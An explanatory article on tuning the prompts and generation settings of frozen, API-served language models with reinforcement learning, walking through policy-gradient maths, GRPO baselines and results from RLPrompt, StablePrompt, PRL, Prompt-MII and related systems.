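# Reinforcement learning for tuning the prompts and settings of deployed language models

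## What can be tuned when the model's weights stay fixed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word), the probability that this token comes next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. An organisation that builds a product on a deployed model can therefore change the product's behaviour by changing either the weights or what goes in with each request. People have done the second by hand for years and call it prompt engineering. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from scores on attempts and need no correct answers to copy, can automate it. The deployed model is then called the task model because it does the work, with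 its weights fixed, while its inputs or settings change.

### What the model receives on each call

A shop might run a customer-support assistant on a model it can reach only through an API, the interface through which a provider accepts requests and returns outputs. When a customer writes that a parcel is nine days late, the shop's software adds a lot of other material to the message before sending it to the model.

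| Part of the request | In the support assistant | What the shop can change |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions before every customer's message: tone, refund limits, when to call in a human colleague | All of it |
| Examples | Two old tickets with good replies | Which ones, how many, in what order |
| Tool definitions | An order lookup and a refund function | Wording and selection |
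| Retrieved text | The help-centre article that a search finds for this ticket | The search and the articles |
| Earlier messages | The conversation up to this point | Little, on some models |
| User prompt | "My parcel is nine days late" | Nothing, since the customer writes it |
| Generation settings | Reasoning effort, a cap on length, the choice of model | Whatever values the provider accepts |

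The model receives all the text parts as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show who wrote what. Like the rest of the sequence, the system prompt works by shifting the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Training makes the model give it extra authority, but that authority has limits, and the provider keeps some controls for itself. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 runs behind safety classifiers that can decline a request regardless of the shop's instructions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also describes a check on the conversation's history. If the shop edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back the model's later reasoning, the request can fail. Anthropic advises appending new instructions and leaving the old ones in place.

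Generation settings are the non-text controls on a model call. The most familiar are temperature and top-p, which affect how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token. Providers are withdrawing both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error if it sets either one, although the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts both. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows much the same for OpenAI's reasoning models, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. Google kept the temperature control on Gemini 3 but strongly recommended leaving it at the default of 1.0, according to *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. The software developer Schmalbach reports that two later Gemini models accept temperature and top-p but ignore them.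 This is worse for a tuning procedure than an error, because the request succeeds, the scores still vary by chance, and an optimiser can settle on a "best" temperature that has no effect.

Reasoning effort has largely taken their place. It guides how much intermediate text the model generates before its answer, and so trades quality against delay and cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels, from low to max. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for the earlier GPT-5.5, lists customer support as a common use of low effort. If an operator leaves the field out, the provider's default applies, and that default can change between models. It is high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5. The operator can also choose the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* presents GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper model that performs nearly as well as Astra, so the shop could send easy tickets to Sol and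 hard ones to Astra.

### Weights and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material, which changes its weights and so its behaviour, even on an unchanged prompt. It requires either a copy of the weights, which developers of open-weight models publish, or a provider willing to run the training on its own machines. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Some hosted fine-tuning remains, since Microsoft (2026) published instructions in April for training OpenAI's o4-mini through Azure, but o4-mini is an old model. An organisation that wants one of OpenAI's newest models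 and has no fine-tuning history is limited to the right-hand column of the table above.

### A prompt as an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action worked. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In the shop's case, the action is a system prompt or a setting, and the environment includes the task model, the customers and their tickets. In most writing on reinforcement learning for language models, the model is the agent, but here the agent can operate and observe the model but cannot alter it.

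Suppose the shop gives a ticket a reward of 1 if no human colleague had to step in and the customer does not return with the same problem within seven days, and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete run of the assistant, ending in this score. The optimiser raises the score as a proxy reward for what the shop wants, which is to solve customers' problems, but the assistant also earns a 1 when a customer gives up.

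Write $z$ for the prompt, $x$ for the ticket, $y$ for the task model's output and $R(y)$ for the reward. The shop then wants

$$\max_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid z,x)}\big[R(y)\big],$$

the prompt with the highest average reward over tickets and over the random draws in the task model's replies. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, an early system that trained a small network to write prompts, stated nearly the same objective for prompts of a fixed number of tokens.

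Machine learning usually maximises a quantity by computing its gradient, the direction in which a small change to each number raises the quantity fastest, and taking a small step that way. Two things prevent this when tuning a text prompt through an API. Tokens are discrete, so there is no text one per cent of the way from "refund" to "replacement". The API also returns only outputs, without the derivatives that make up the gradient. Soft prompts avoid the first problem by replacing tokens with vectors of continuous numbers, which gradient descent can adjust. But computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, and a text API doesn't accept such vectors. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ prompts of just five tokens.

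### The policy gradient

With reinforcement learning, the shop can get past the obstacle by adjusting the parameters $\theta$ of a probability distribution over prompts, $\pi_\theta(z)$. It keeps these parameters on its own computer. The distribution is called the policy. When it is a separate trainable model that writes or edits prompts for the task model, it is called a prompt policy.

Let $r(z)$ be the average reward that prompt $z$ earns. The policy's expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\,r(z)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

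$$\nabla J=\sum_z r(z)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from the policy, so the shop can estimate it by sampling. It draws a prompt, runs it on a ticket, and multiplies the score by the gradient of that prompt's log-probability. A prompt that scores well becomes more probable. The task model's own probabilities are part of $r(z)$ and do not depend on $\theta$, so the shop doesn't need their derivatives. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that whatever belongs to the environment drops out of the gradient.

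As it stands the estimate is very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, every prompt that happens to resolve its ticket gets a push upwards, the bad ones included. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, any number that does not depend on the prompt drawn. Since probabilities always sum to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]=b\sum_z\nabla\pi_\theta(z)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

and so

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(z)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

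The baseline does not change the average gradient, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the gradient's variance. Methods that use this formula are called policy gradient methods. They raise the probability of an action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the baseline.

A small example shows how much this helps. Suppose the shop's policy picks between two system prompts with equal probability, and that prompt A resolves 70% of tickets and prompt B 60%. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of picking A, the true gradient is 0.025. Without a baseline, an estimate from one ticket is +0.5, 0 or −0.5, and the shop must average the estimates from about 260 tickets before the typical random error is as small as the gradient. With a baseline of 0.65, the average success rate, about 90 tickets are enough.

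Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, used this estimator to tune prompt tokens with access only to the task model's outputs. Their policy was a table of probabilities with one row for each position in the prompt. They found that the plain estimator had difficulty converging. Their baseline was the average loss of all the prompts sampled in the same step.

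GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which dates from 2024, also takes its baseline from a group of samples. The method it displaced, known as PPO, trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as the baseline. As Shen and colleagues explain, that network has to be about as large as the model in training, and it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse. GRPO does without it. It draws a group of $G$ samples, scores them all, and gives sample $i$ the weight

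$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (The full method also limits how far the policy can move in one update and penalises drift from a reference model.) If four candidate prompts resolve 60, 62, 68 and 70% of a batch of tickets, their weights are about −1.2, −0.7, +0.7 and +1.2.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can exaggerate chance differences between prompts. If the four prompts had scored 64.5, 64.7, 65.3 and 65.5%, the weights would have been exactly the same, even though a spread of one percentage point may only reflect which tickets came up. The division does serve a sensible purpose, putting easy and hard inputs on one scale. Deng and colleagues applied the same formula to prompts for that purpose in 2022, two years before GRPO, and called the result an input-specific z-score.

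### One choice or a chain of them

If every ticket consisted of one question and one reply, choosing a prompt for it would be a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The result of each choice is seen at once, and the choice doesn't affect which ticket arrives next. When the choice can also depend on the situation, such as a terse prompt for delivery questions and a more careful one for refunds, the problem is called a contextual bandit.

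In a multi-step problem, each action changes the situation in which the agent acts next. Support conversations easily become multi-step problems. Anthropic announced at the release of Claude Opus 4.8 that developers can insert new system instructions partway through a task, and on some later models it offers, in beta, the ability to change reasoning effort between messages. Suppose the shop uses low effort on the first reply to save money, and the reply misreads the complaint. The customer's second message is longer and angrier, and the policy has to choose again in a worse situation that its first choice helped create.

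The mathematics barely changes. The policy gradient sums the log-probability terms of all the actions in the conversation and weights each one by the rewards that come after it, since no action can influence an earlier reward. The main difficulty is assigning credit to individual choices. If the only reward is a 0 or a 1 when the ticket closes, every choice gets the same credit, and it takes many conversations to find out which ones mattered.

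A prompt policy that writes its prompt token by token falls in between. Each token is an action that depends on the tokens before it. But the task model receives only the finished prompt, and the policy gets one reward, so the whole prompt can be treated as a single action whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Whether the shop faces a bandit problem depends on whether its replies affect later tickets. If a botched reply on Monday brings the same customer back on Wednesday with a new ticket, the two tickets are not independent, but a bandit method will treat them as if they were.

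### Three procedures that can share one reward

The shop could use its ticket score in any of three procedures, and people loosely describe all three as using reinforcement learning to improve the assistant.

Reinforcement learning on the task model's weights treats the model as the agent and its reply as the action. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a hosted version in which a grader programmed by the customer scores each candidate response. Training then produces a different model by shifting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Most published research on GRPO concerns this kind of weight training.

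Reinforcement learning on a separate prompt policy applies the same gradient to different parameters. Only the network that writes the prompts learns, while the unaltered task model still produces the replies. The prompt network can be far smaller than the task model. Deng and colleagues trained one layer added inside a compact frozen model, then discarded the layer and kept the text it had learned to write. The reward is noisier than when a model trains on its own replies, where the score applies directly to the tokens the model chose. A prompt policy's score also depends on how the task model processes the ticket and on that model's random sampling, which Deng and colleagues blamed for rewards that were extremely unstable and hard to learn from.

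Prompt search needs no policy gradient. In its simplest form, someone writes or generates fifty system prompts, runs each on the same few hundred tickets and keeps the best. More elaborate versions use the scores to decide which prompts to revise next. In reflective prompt search, of which GEPA is the best-known example, a language model reads through failed runs and proposes new wording. The reward ranks candidates or guides the revisions, but the prompts don't come from trainable parameters and the calculation uses no log-probabilities. The result is a piece of text, just as it is when a prompt policy settles on one fixed prompt, and you can't tell from the text alone which method produced it.

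## Training a model to write prompts

RLPrompt, which Deng and colleagues released in 2022, uses a prompt policy that is close to as small as such policies get. It freezes distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and inserts a small trainable network just before the stage that turns the model's internal representation of a text into next-token probabilities. Training changes only the inserted network's 3.1 million parameters, which equal 3.8% of distilGPT-2's count.

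### One training step in RLPrompt

One of the tasks was to label film reviews as positive or negative. The task model, RoBERTa-large, dates from 2019 and fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The software put the prompt after the review and a blank after the prompt, then compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The likelier word counted as the answer. A prompt had two or five tokens, and each training step went like this:

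1. distilGPT-2 takes in a placeholder word and the prompt tokens chosen so far. The trainable network adjusts the result, and the software draws the next token from the 256 most probable ones.
2. Once the prompt is complete, the software inserts it after every training review and runs RoBERTa-large on each.
3. A formula converts RoBERTa-large's probabilities into a reward and averages it over the reviews.
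4. The reward updates the trainable network. The derivatives run back through distilGPT-2, while RoBERTa-large supplies only its outputs.

Deng and colleagues trained the network with soft Q-learning, a relative of the policy gradient that treats the network's raw score for each token as an estimate of future reward. They chose it because it often beat ordinary policy gradients in their preliminary tests. A run for a five-token prompt takes 12,000 steps, and each step tests 16 prompts on 32 training reviews, so the task model performs about six million evaluations. That took around four hours on one graphics card, but running six million support conversations through an API would be much less practical.

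### Two repairs to the reward

If the reward for the film reviews is simply the probability that RoBERTa-large gives to the correct word, a policy can find prompts that push the model hard towards one answer whatever the review. For example, with one positive and one negative review, a prompt that makes "great" 99% probable for both gets an average reward of 0.50. That is not far below the 0.55 for a prompt that makes the correct word 55% probable for each.

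Deng and colleagues therefore rewarded the gap between the correct label $c$ and its strongest competitor, with a larger multiplier for correct answers:

$$R=\begin{cases}200\,\mathrm{Gap} & \text{if } \mathrm{Gap}>0\\ 180\,\mathrm{Gap} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \mathrm{Gap}=P(c)-\max_{c'\neq c}P(c').$$

The lopsided prompt now scores 9.8 and the prompt that gets both reviews right scores 20. The team called this a piecewise reward and described it as a large, sudden bonus for success. With the multipliers they chose, however, the reward only rises slightly faster once an answer becomes correct. In this example, the better prompt's advantage comes entirely from the gap, and the unequal multipliers reduce that advantage by raising the lopsided prompt's score from 0 to 9.8. Still, when the team removed the piecewise component and repeated the training five times on each of two datasets,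 it found strong prompts less consistently.

The other fix is the input-specific z-score mentioned earlier. It mattered most in style transfer, where GPT-2 had to change a restaurant review from negative to positive, or the reverse, while keeping its content. Some sentences need only one word changed while others need rebuilding, so a poor prompt tried on an easy sentence can outscore a good prompt tried on a hard one, and the update then strengthens the wrong prompt. To prevent this, the system tried four prompts on each sentence and computed the z-scores within that group. Without this step, training collapsed easily at the original settings, and the team had to rescale the rewards by hand before it could make a comparison. Even then, the version with z-scores did better and varied less between runs.

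### Results from a few dozen examples

Every method got 16 labelled examples per class for training and the same number for validation. Across seven datasets of sentiment and news topics, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy and two-token prompts averaged 74.4%. The best competing method, which combined ordinary tokens with 50 soft ones, averaged 74.7%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large's weights on the same examples gave 69.5%, and prompts written by people gave 68.6%.

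Fine-tuning was clearly more accurate on four further datasets, averaging 84.1% against 68.0%. Deng and colleagues point out that datasets with many classes supply more training examples under this rule, which favours methods that adjust many numbers. That cannot fully explain the gap, because fine-tuning also led by 89.0% to 81.2% on a dataset for separating subjective from objective sentences, which has two classes and so only 32 training examples.

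In the style-transfer experiments, the main score multiplies content, style and fluency for each sentence. With GPT-2-xl as the task model, learned prompts averaged 61.4 and human-written ones 53.4. But the three human prompts scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4 individually, and the three learned prompts 62.8, 62.6 and 58.9. Training matched the best human prompt and avoided the bad ones, but so would testing all three human prompts with the same scoring function and keeping the best.

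### Prompts that nobody can read

One learned prompt for making a review positive was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". For sorting news, the string "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% accuracy with RoBERTa-large, compared with 76.9% for the human-written prompt. Such strings are awkward for anyone who has to approve a prompt before it goes live, so Deng and colleagues measured how performance changed when the policy could choose only among the 20 most probable tokens under GPT-2 at each position. The prompts became phrases like "I love my life (", and their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step, fell from about 254,000 to 82.1. The combined score also fell, from 61.4 to about 46.7.

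The loss appears when a prompt has to be both fluent and five tokens long. Readable prompts aren't worse in general, since the human prompt that scored 62.3 was readable but much longer.

The prompts also worked on models other than the one they were learned on. Two-token prompts learned on RoBERTa-base labelled film reviews with 88.2% accuracy on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 76.8% when prompts learned on RoBERTa-large were used on the smallest RoBERTa. Prompts from the largest GPT-2 model in this test reached 87.8% on RoBERTa-large, even though GPT-2 continues text and RoBERTa fills in blanks. Deng and colleagues suggested learning prompts on a small model to save compute, then using them on a large one.

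Later tests of RLPrompt are less encouraging. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, ran the published RLPrompt strings both in a chat model's format and as plain text, and kept each string's best result. The five-token strings averaged 63.9% over seven datasets, against 80.4% for the readable prompts from their own system. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *StablePrompt*, retrained RLPrompt for Gemma-7B, a Google model from 2024, and got 61.3%, below the 65.2% of manual prompts. The two results agree, although both teams were testing a competitor's method, and Kwon and colleagues had to use an older model, GPT2-XL, to write the strings because RLPrompt's trainable layer grows with the size of the model.

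### A gradient from API outputs alone

The policy that Diao and colleagues trained in 2022 has no neural network in it. It is the table of probabilities described earlier, with a row for each position in the prompt. For every batch of training sentences, the user's computer draws $I$ prompts from the table, puts each one in front of the sentences and sends them to the API. From the returned predictions it computes a loss $L_k$ for prompt $k$, which is low when the predictions match the labels. The policy-gradient estimate for row $i$, with the average loss $\bar L$ as the baseline, is

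$$g_i=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L_k-\bar L\big)\,\nabla_{p_i}\log P\big(t_i^{(k)}\big),$$

where $t_i^{(k)}$ is the entry drawn at position $i$. The last factor requires no information from the API. It equals $1/p$ for the entry drawn, where $p$ is that entry's probability, and $-1/p$ for every other entry in the row, because the row has to sum to 1.

Suppose the computer draws two prompts. One has "review" at the first position and the other has "opinion", each with probability 0.05. The prompts' losses are 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6, so the deviations are −0.2 and +0.2. For "review" the two terms are −0.2 × 20 and 0.2 × (−20), which add up to −8. For "opinion" the total is +8, and for every other entry the terms cancel. A step of size 0.001 against the gradient raises "review" to 0.058 and lowers "opinion" to 0.042. If a step leaves a row that is not a valid set of probabilities,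 the algorithm replaces it with the nearest valid set.

The rows are independent, so this policy can't learn that one word should follow another. Diao and colleagues partly made up for this by filling the table with short phrases that occur often in the training sentences. They limited the list to between 50 and 200 entries because longer lists made training unstable or caused it to diverge. The factor $1/p$ may explain this, since with 50,000 equally likely tokens it would multiply every deviation in the loss by 50,000.

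The method lets users keep the labels local and send only queries, and the team reported gains over all its baselines on eleven datasets. The team used small training sets partly because of cost. One pass over 10,000 sentences with the largest GPT-3 model cost about six dollars, and training takes many passes.

### Full language models as prompt policies

The systems of 2022 produced fragments, but a support assistant's instructions run to paragraphs, so the policy that writes them has to be a capable language model. One way to train it is to have it imitate a collection of good prompts. In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (2023), a rewriter trained this way almost always copied, reordered or deleted parts of the original prompt, because the good prompts it imitated were rearrangements of those parts. Reinforcement learning with the whole vocabulary available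 allowed it to add words.

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to general tasks. It trained Google's PaLM 2-S to rewrite existing instructions, rewarding it according to how well the task model performed with the new version. StablePrompt and PRL used open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to write the prompts. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy to write instructions for tasks not seen in training. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the systems by the scores below.

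| System | What the policy writes | Reward | Constraint on the policy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRewrite, by Kong and colleagues | A rewrite of one starting instruction | The task's own metric, such as accuracy | PPO with a KL penalty | Arithmetic word problems: 53.6%, from 29.9% with the starting instruction |
| StablePrompt, by Kwon and colleagues | A new instruction, from sample inputs and outputs | Accuracy plus a small term for the margin | PPO with a KL penalty towards a movable anchor | Six tasks: 76.4%, manual prompts 65.2% |
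| PRL, by Batorski and colleagues | Reasoning, then a refined base prompt | Points for correct format and correct answers | GRPO with a KL penalty | Seven tasks: 82.1%, two sets of human prompts 75.6% and 78.3% |
| Prompt-MII, by Xiao and colleagues | A new instruction, from labelled examples of any classification task | F1 on 20 held-out examples | GRPO without a KL penalty | 90 unseen tasks: F1 0.433, from 0.343 before training |

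F1 combines two error rates, false alarms and misses, into one number between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues averaged it over the classes, so rare labels counted as much as common ones.

### How far the policy may drift

The KL penalty in the table limits how far training moves the policy $\pi_\theta$ from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\right],$$

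the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over prompts that the current policy writes. A string of gibberish is very improbable under an ordinary language model, so a policy that starts to favour it pays a large penalty. Kong and colleagues credit this penalty, together with a capable starting model, for the fact that all their rewritten prompts were readable.

The choice of reference involves a tradeoff. Using the policy from one step ago keeps each step small, but a run of misleading rewards can still move the policy far from where it started. Using the original model keeps the policy fluent but limits how far it can search. Kwon and colleagues used an anchor, a saved copy of the policy, as the reference. Every five updates, they compared the current policy with the anchor. If the current policy was better by enough, it became the new anchor, and if it was worse by enough, they went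 back to the anchor. The anchored version averaged 76.4% over their six tasks, compared with 74.2% when the reference was the original model and 73.3% when it was the previous step. One of the simpler versions did better on two of the six tasks, so the advantage is modest.

Xiao and colleagues dropped the penalty to encourage exploration, and their policy still wrote in natural language. The variety of its 3,430 training datasets may have made the penalty unnecessary, since a meaningless string that happens to suit one dataset earns no reward on the next.

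### What these systems reward

With 32 training examples, accuracy changes in steps of about three percentage points, so many prompts tie. In StablePrompt, Kwon and colleagues broke ties by adding a margin to the reward, much like RLPrompt's gap. They weighted accuracy by 10 and the margin by 0.1. One more correct answer then adds 0.31 to the reward, while the margin can change it by at most 0.2, so a more confident prompt can't outscore a more accurate one. StablePrompt was less accurate without the margin term.

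Kong and colleagues compared several rewards on questions people had typed into Google. The starting instruction got 24.1% of answers exactly right, and training with a reward for exact matches raised this to 29.3%. A reward for partial word overlap reached 30.6%, since it separates a near miss from a complete failure. Rewarding only a low perplexity of the correct answer reduced the score to 12.7%. A prompt can make the right answer more probable without making it the answer the model gives. Adding the perplexity reward to the word-overlap reward gave the best result, 32.3%.

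In PRL, the policy earns up to 1.5 points for putting its reasoning and its prompt inside the required markers, regardless of how the prompt performs on the task. In classification, it earns up to 2 more for valid and correct answers from the task model. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, the points for markers stop affecting training once every sample earns them. Xiao and colleagues used no format reward and instead appended a fixed line listing the permitted labels to every instruction.

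### Editing a prompt and writing one afresh

PRewrite and PRL start from an existing instruction, so its quality affects their results. For the arithmetic problems in PRewrite's table entry, the starting instruction was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. The trained policy replaced it with a plain request for a clear and concise solution. Much of the gain from 29.9% to 53.6% therefore reflects how poor the starting instruction was. With the larger PaLM 2-L as the task model, the score rose from 37.0% to 83.8%, about the same as the 83.9% achieved by Promptbreeder, a search method that involves no training.

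Some of Kong and colleagues' edits were tiny. For news sorting, the rewrite changed a few words and removed the numbers in front of the four categories, and accuracy rose from 76.9% to 84.5%. For film reviews, the policy cut a full paragraph down to "sentiment classification" and gained 0.2 points.

An editing policy can arrive at a similar prompt from different starting texts. When Batorski and colleagues restarted PRL from one of its own finished prompts, it produced similar wording and scored 78.3%, against 78.6% when it started from the manual instruction. During training, the policy also began adding worked examples to its prompts, such as made-up film reviews with labels, although the reward had no term for them. Deleting the examples from the finished prompt lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 66.8% in classifying sentences as subjective or objective, but by less than 1.5 points on three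 other datasets.

A policy that writes a prompt from scratch, as in StablePrompt and Prompt-MII, is given only sample inputs and outputs. That suits a classification task, where the labels define what is wanted. But the support shop has rules that may never come up in its tickets. If no customer in the sample asks for a refund above the limit, a prompt written from the sample will not mention the limit. An editing policy starts from text that contains the rule, though it can still delete the rule if no training ticket tests it.

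### Training or picking the winner

StablePrompt, PRL and one version of PRewrite generate many prompts and keep the best, so some of their results come from selection rather than training. Every 100 steps, PRL draws ten prompts, scores them on validation data and keeps the best one so far. When it chooses only among prompts from the end of training, its average falls from 82.1% to 79.5%, which is below the 81.1% scored on the same tasks by a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines prompts. Batorski and colleagues also tested selection without training. They drew up to 100 prompts from a model ten times the size of their policy and kept the best on validation data, but accuracy levelled off well below PRL's. The trained policy therefore produces better candidates, but PRL needs both training and selection to beat competing methods.

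In PRewrite, picking the best of ten sampled rewrites scored 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than using the policy's single most probable rewrite. StablePrompt's scores should be read with more caution, because Kwon and colleagues ran the five prompts with the highest training reward on the test data and reported the best result. Choosing a prompt by its test score inflates the result. They describe this as RLPrompt's procedure, but in that paper Deng and colleagues reported the average of three prompts that they had chosen on validation data.

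### One prompt per task or one per query

Most of these systems produce one prompt per task. The shop would train the policy once, copy the best prompt into its system prompt and switch the policy off. After that, it pays extra only for the length of the prompt. But training takes a lot of computing and has to start again for each task. Batorski and colleagues gave each PRL run 48 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, though good prompts often appeared well before the end. They also found that the benefit shrank as the task model grew. On film reviews, PRL added 3.9 points to a manual prompt with a 7-billion-parameter task model, 2.8 with 14 billion and 2.4 with 32 billion, the largest they tried.

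Prompt-MII trains one policy across thousands of tasks, after which the policy can write an instruction for a new task in one pass from a handful of labelled examples. With Llama-3.1-8B and 20 examples, the instructions averaged an F1 of 0.433 and used about 900 tokens. Pasting 100 examples into the prompt gave 0.430 and used about 11,500. GEPA, the reflective prompt search mentioned earlier, reached 0.299 with 150 model calls per task. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models this small are poor at diagnosing their own mistakes, so the comparison may put GEPA at a disadvantage.

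The approach has limits. With Qwen2.5-7B, a prompt with 100 pasted examples scored 0.482, clearly above the best trained result of 0.441. The trained policies also got worse when given more than 20 examples, perhaps because training had limited their input to 4,000 tokens. A policy works best with the task model it was trained with. The policy trained with Llama wrote instructions for Qwen that scored between 0.391 and 0.415. These were better than instructions from an untrained Qwen, but the policy trained with Qwen scored higher, between 0.409 and 0.441.

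A policy can also write a new prompt for every query, which makes choosing a prompt a contextual bandit problem. In the per-query version of StablePrompt, the policy receives the current question and a few solved examples, and its reward depends on that question alone. Kwon and colleagues compared the two versions on exam questions from 57 subjects. Using one prompt per subject averaged 56.3%, and using one per question averaged 57.5%. The difference was larger on a set of elementary science questions, where a single prompt scored 72.2% and per-query prompts scored 78.7%. For a question about a regression model with a large negative coefficient, the subject-wide prompt contained general advice about understanding the input, while the per-query prompt included the trade-off between bias and variance.

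That prompt contains subject knowledge as well as instructions. When the policy sees the question, it can answer part of it and pass the result on as a hint, and the score then measures the two models together. The operator also has to keep the policy running and wait for it on every request. A shop that used such a policy for its support tickets could no longer read each prompt before it reached the task model.

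*Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to collaborate with a large one. The small model takes the user's place and interacts with the large model to solve each problem. The large model serves as the training environment, and the operator can substitute a different one both during and after training. Across twelve datasets, the pair did significantly better than the baseline models. Measuring how much of such a gain comes from better prompts would require a comparison with the large model working alone, given the same amount of extra computation.

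## When the reward can tell a good prompt from a bad one

The same optimiser can improve prompts steadily on one task and fail to improve them on another. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the reward explains this difference. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from 2025, as both the prompt policy and the frozen task model. They trained the policy on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on format and wording, and on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A response earned 1 if it met every constraint or gave the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

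At each step, the policy wrote 16 system prompts. The task model answered every training question once or twice with each prompt, and the average score was that prompt's reward. On IFBench, with 64 training questions, the reward rose steadily, and so did accuracy on constraints that were not in the training set. On AIME, with all 30 questions from 2024, the reward stayed flat. GEPA, which doesn't use a policy gradient, also improved on IFBench but not on AIME, so the policy gradient alone can't explain the lack of improvement on AIME.

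### Signal and noise in a prompt's score

Suppose $N$ system prompts compete on a single question, and prompt $n$ leads to a correct answer with probability $p_n$. The optimiser never observes $p_n$. It observes the fraction of correct answers among $M$ responses, which varies around $p_n$ with variance $p_n(1-p_n)/M$. On average, the variance of the $N$ observed scores is then

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2M}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_n(p_n-\bar p)^2,$$

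where $\bar p$ is the mean of the success rates. The first term, the variance among responses, is noise. It would be there even if all the prompts were equally good, and it shrinks as $M$ grows. The second term, the variance among system prompts, is the signal. It measures the real differences between prompts, and $M$ has no effect on it. (The noise term has $(N-1)/N^2$ in place of $1/N$ because the random errors also shift the average from which the software measures the spread.)

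If two prompts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the noise is $\tfrac14(0.25+0.24)/M=0.1225/M$ and the signal is 0.0025, so each prompt needs 49 responses before the signal equals the noise. Even then, the worse prompt gets the higher score about one time in six. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.8, the noise is $0.08/M$ and the signal is 0.09, so the signal exceeds the noise with one response per prompt.

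The signal depends on the square of the gap, so small improvements take very many responses to detect. Distinguishing rates of 0.50 and 0.51 requires about 5,000 responses per prompt. The AIME experiment used two responses to each of 30 questions under each of 16 prompts, which made 960 rollouts per training step, each up to 16,384 tokens long. Gao and colleagues report that collecting the rewards took around 1,400 seconds per step. At that speed, a step with 5,000 rollouts per prompt would take more than a day.

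A weak signal also slows learning directly. With the average reward as the baseline, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the policy gradient:

$$\|\nabla J\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r(z)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\|^2}.$$

If all the prompts that the policy is likely to write are about equally good, the true gradient is close to zero, however precisely the operator measures each prompt's reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a stronger result for training a model's weights. When the reward hardly differs among the outputs that the initial model is likely to produce, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly, which puts a lower bound on the time needed to improve.

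However, high variance at the start does not guarantee fast learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) constructs a case in which the reward with the higher initial variance trains the policy more slowly, because the policy settles on a mediocre output and the variance then collapses.

### How more data can erase the signal

The usual way to reduce noise is to average over more questions. With $K$ questions and $M$ responses to each, the first term falls in proportion to $1/(KM)$. But averaging over more questions can also reduce the second term.

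Suppose the support shop tests two system prompts on two old tickets. The terse prompt resolves a delivery question 80% of the time and a refund dispute 20% of the time, and the careful prompt does the reverse. On either ticket alone, the signal is 0.09 and the noise is $0.08/M$. Averaged over both tickets, each prompt scores 0.5, so the noise halves to $0.04/M$ but the signal falls to zero, and sampling more responses cannot raise it.

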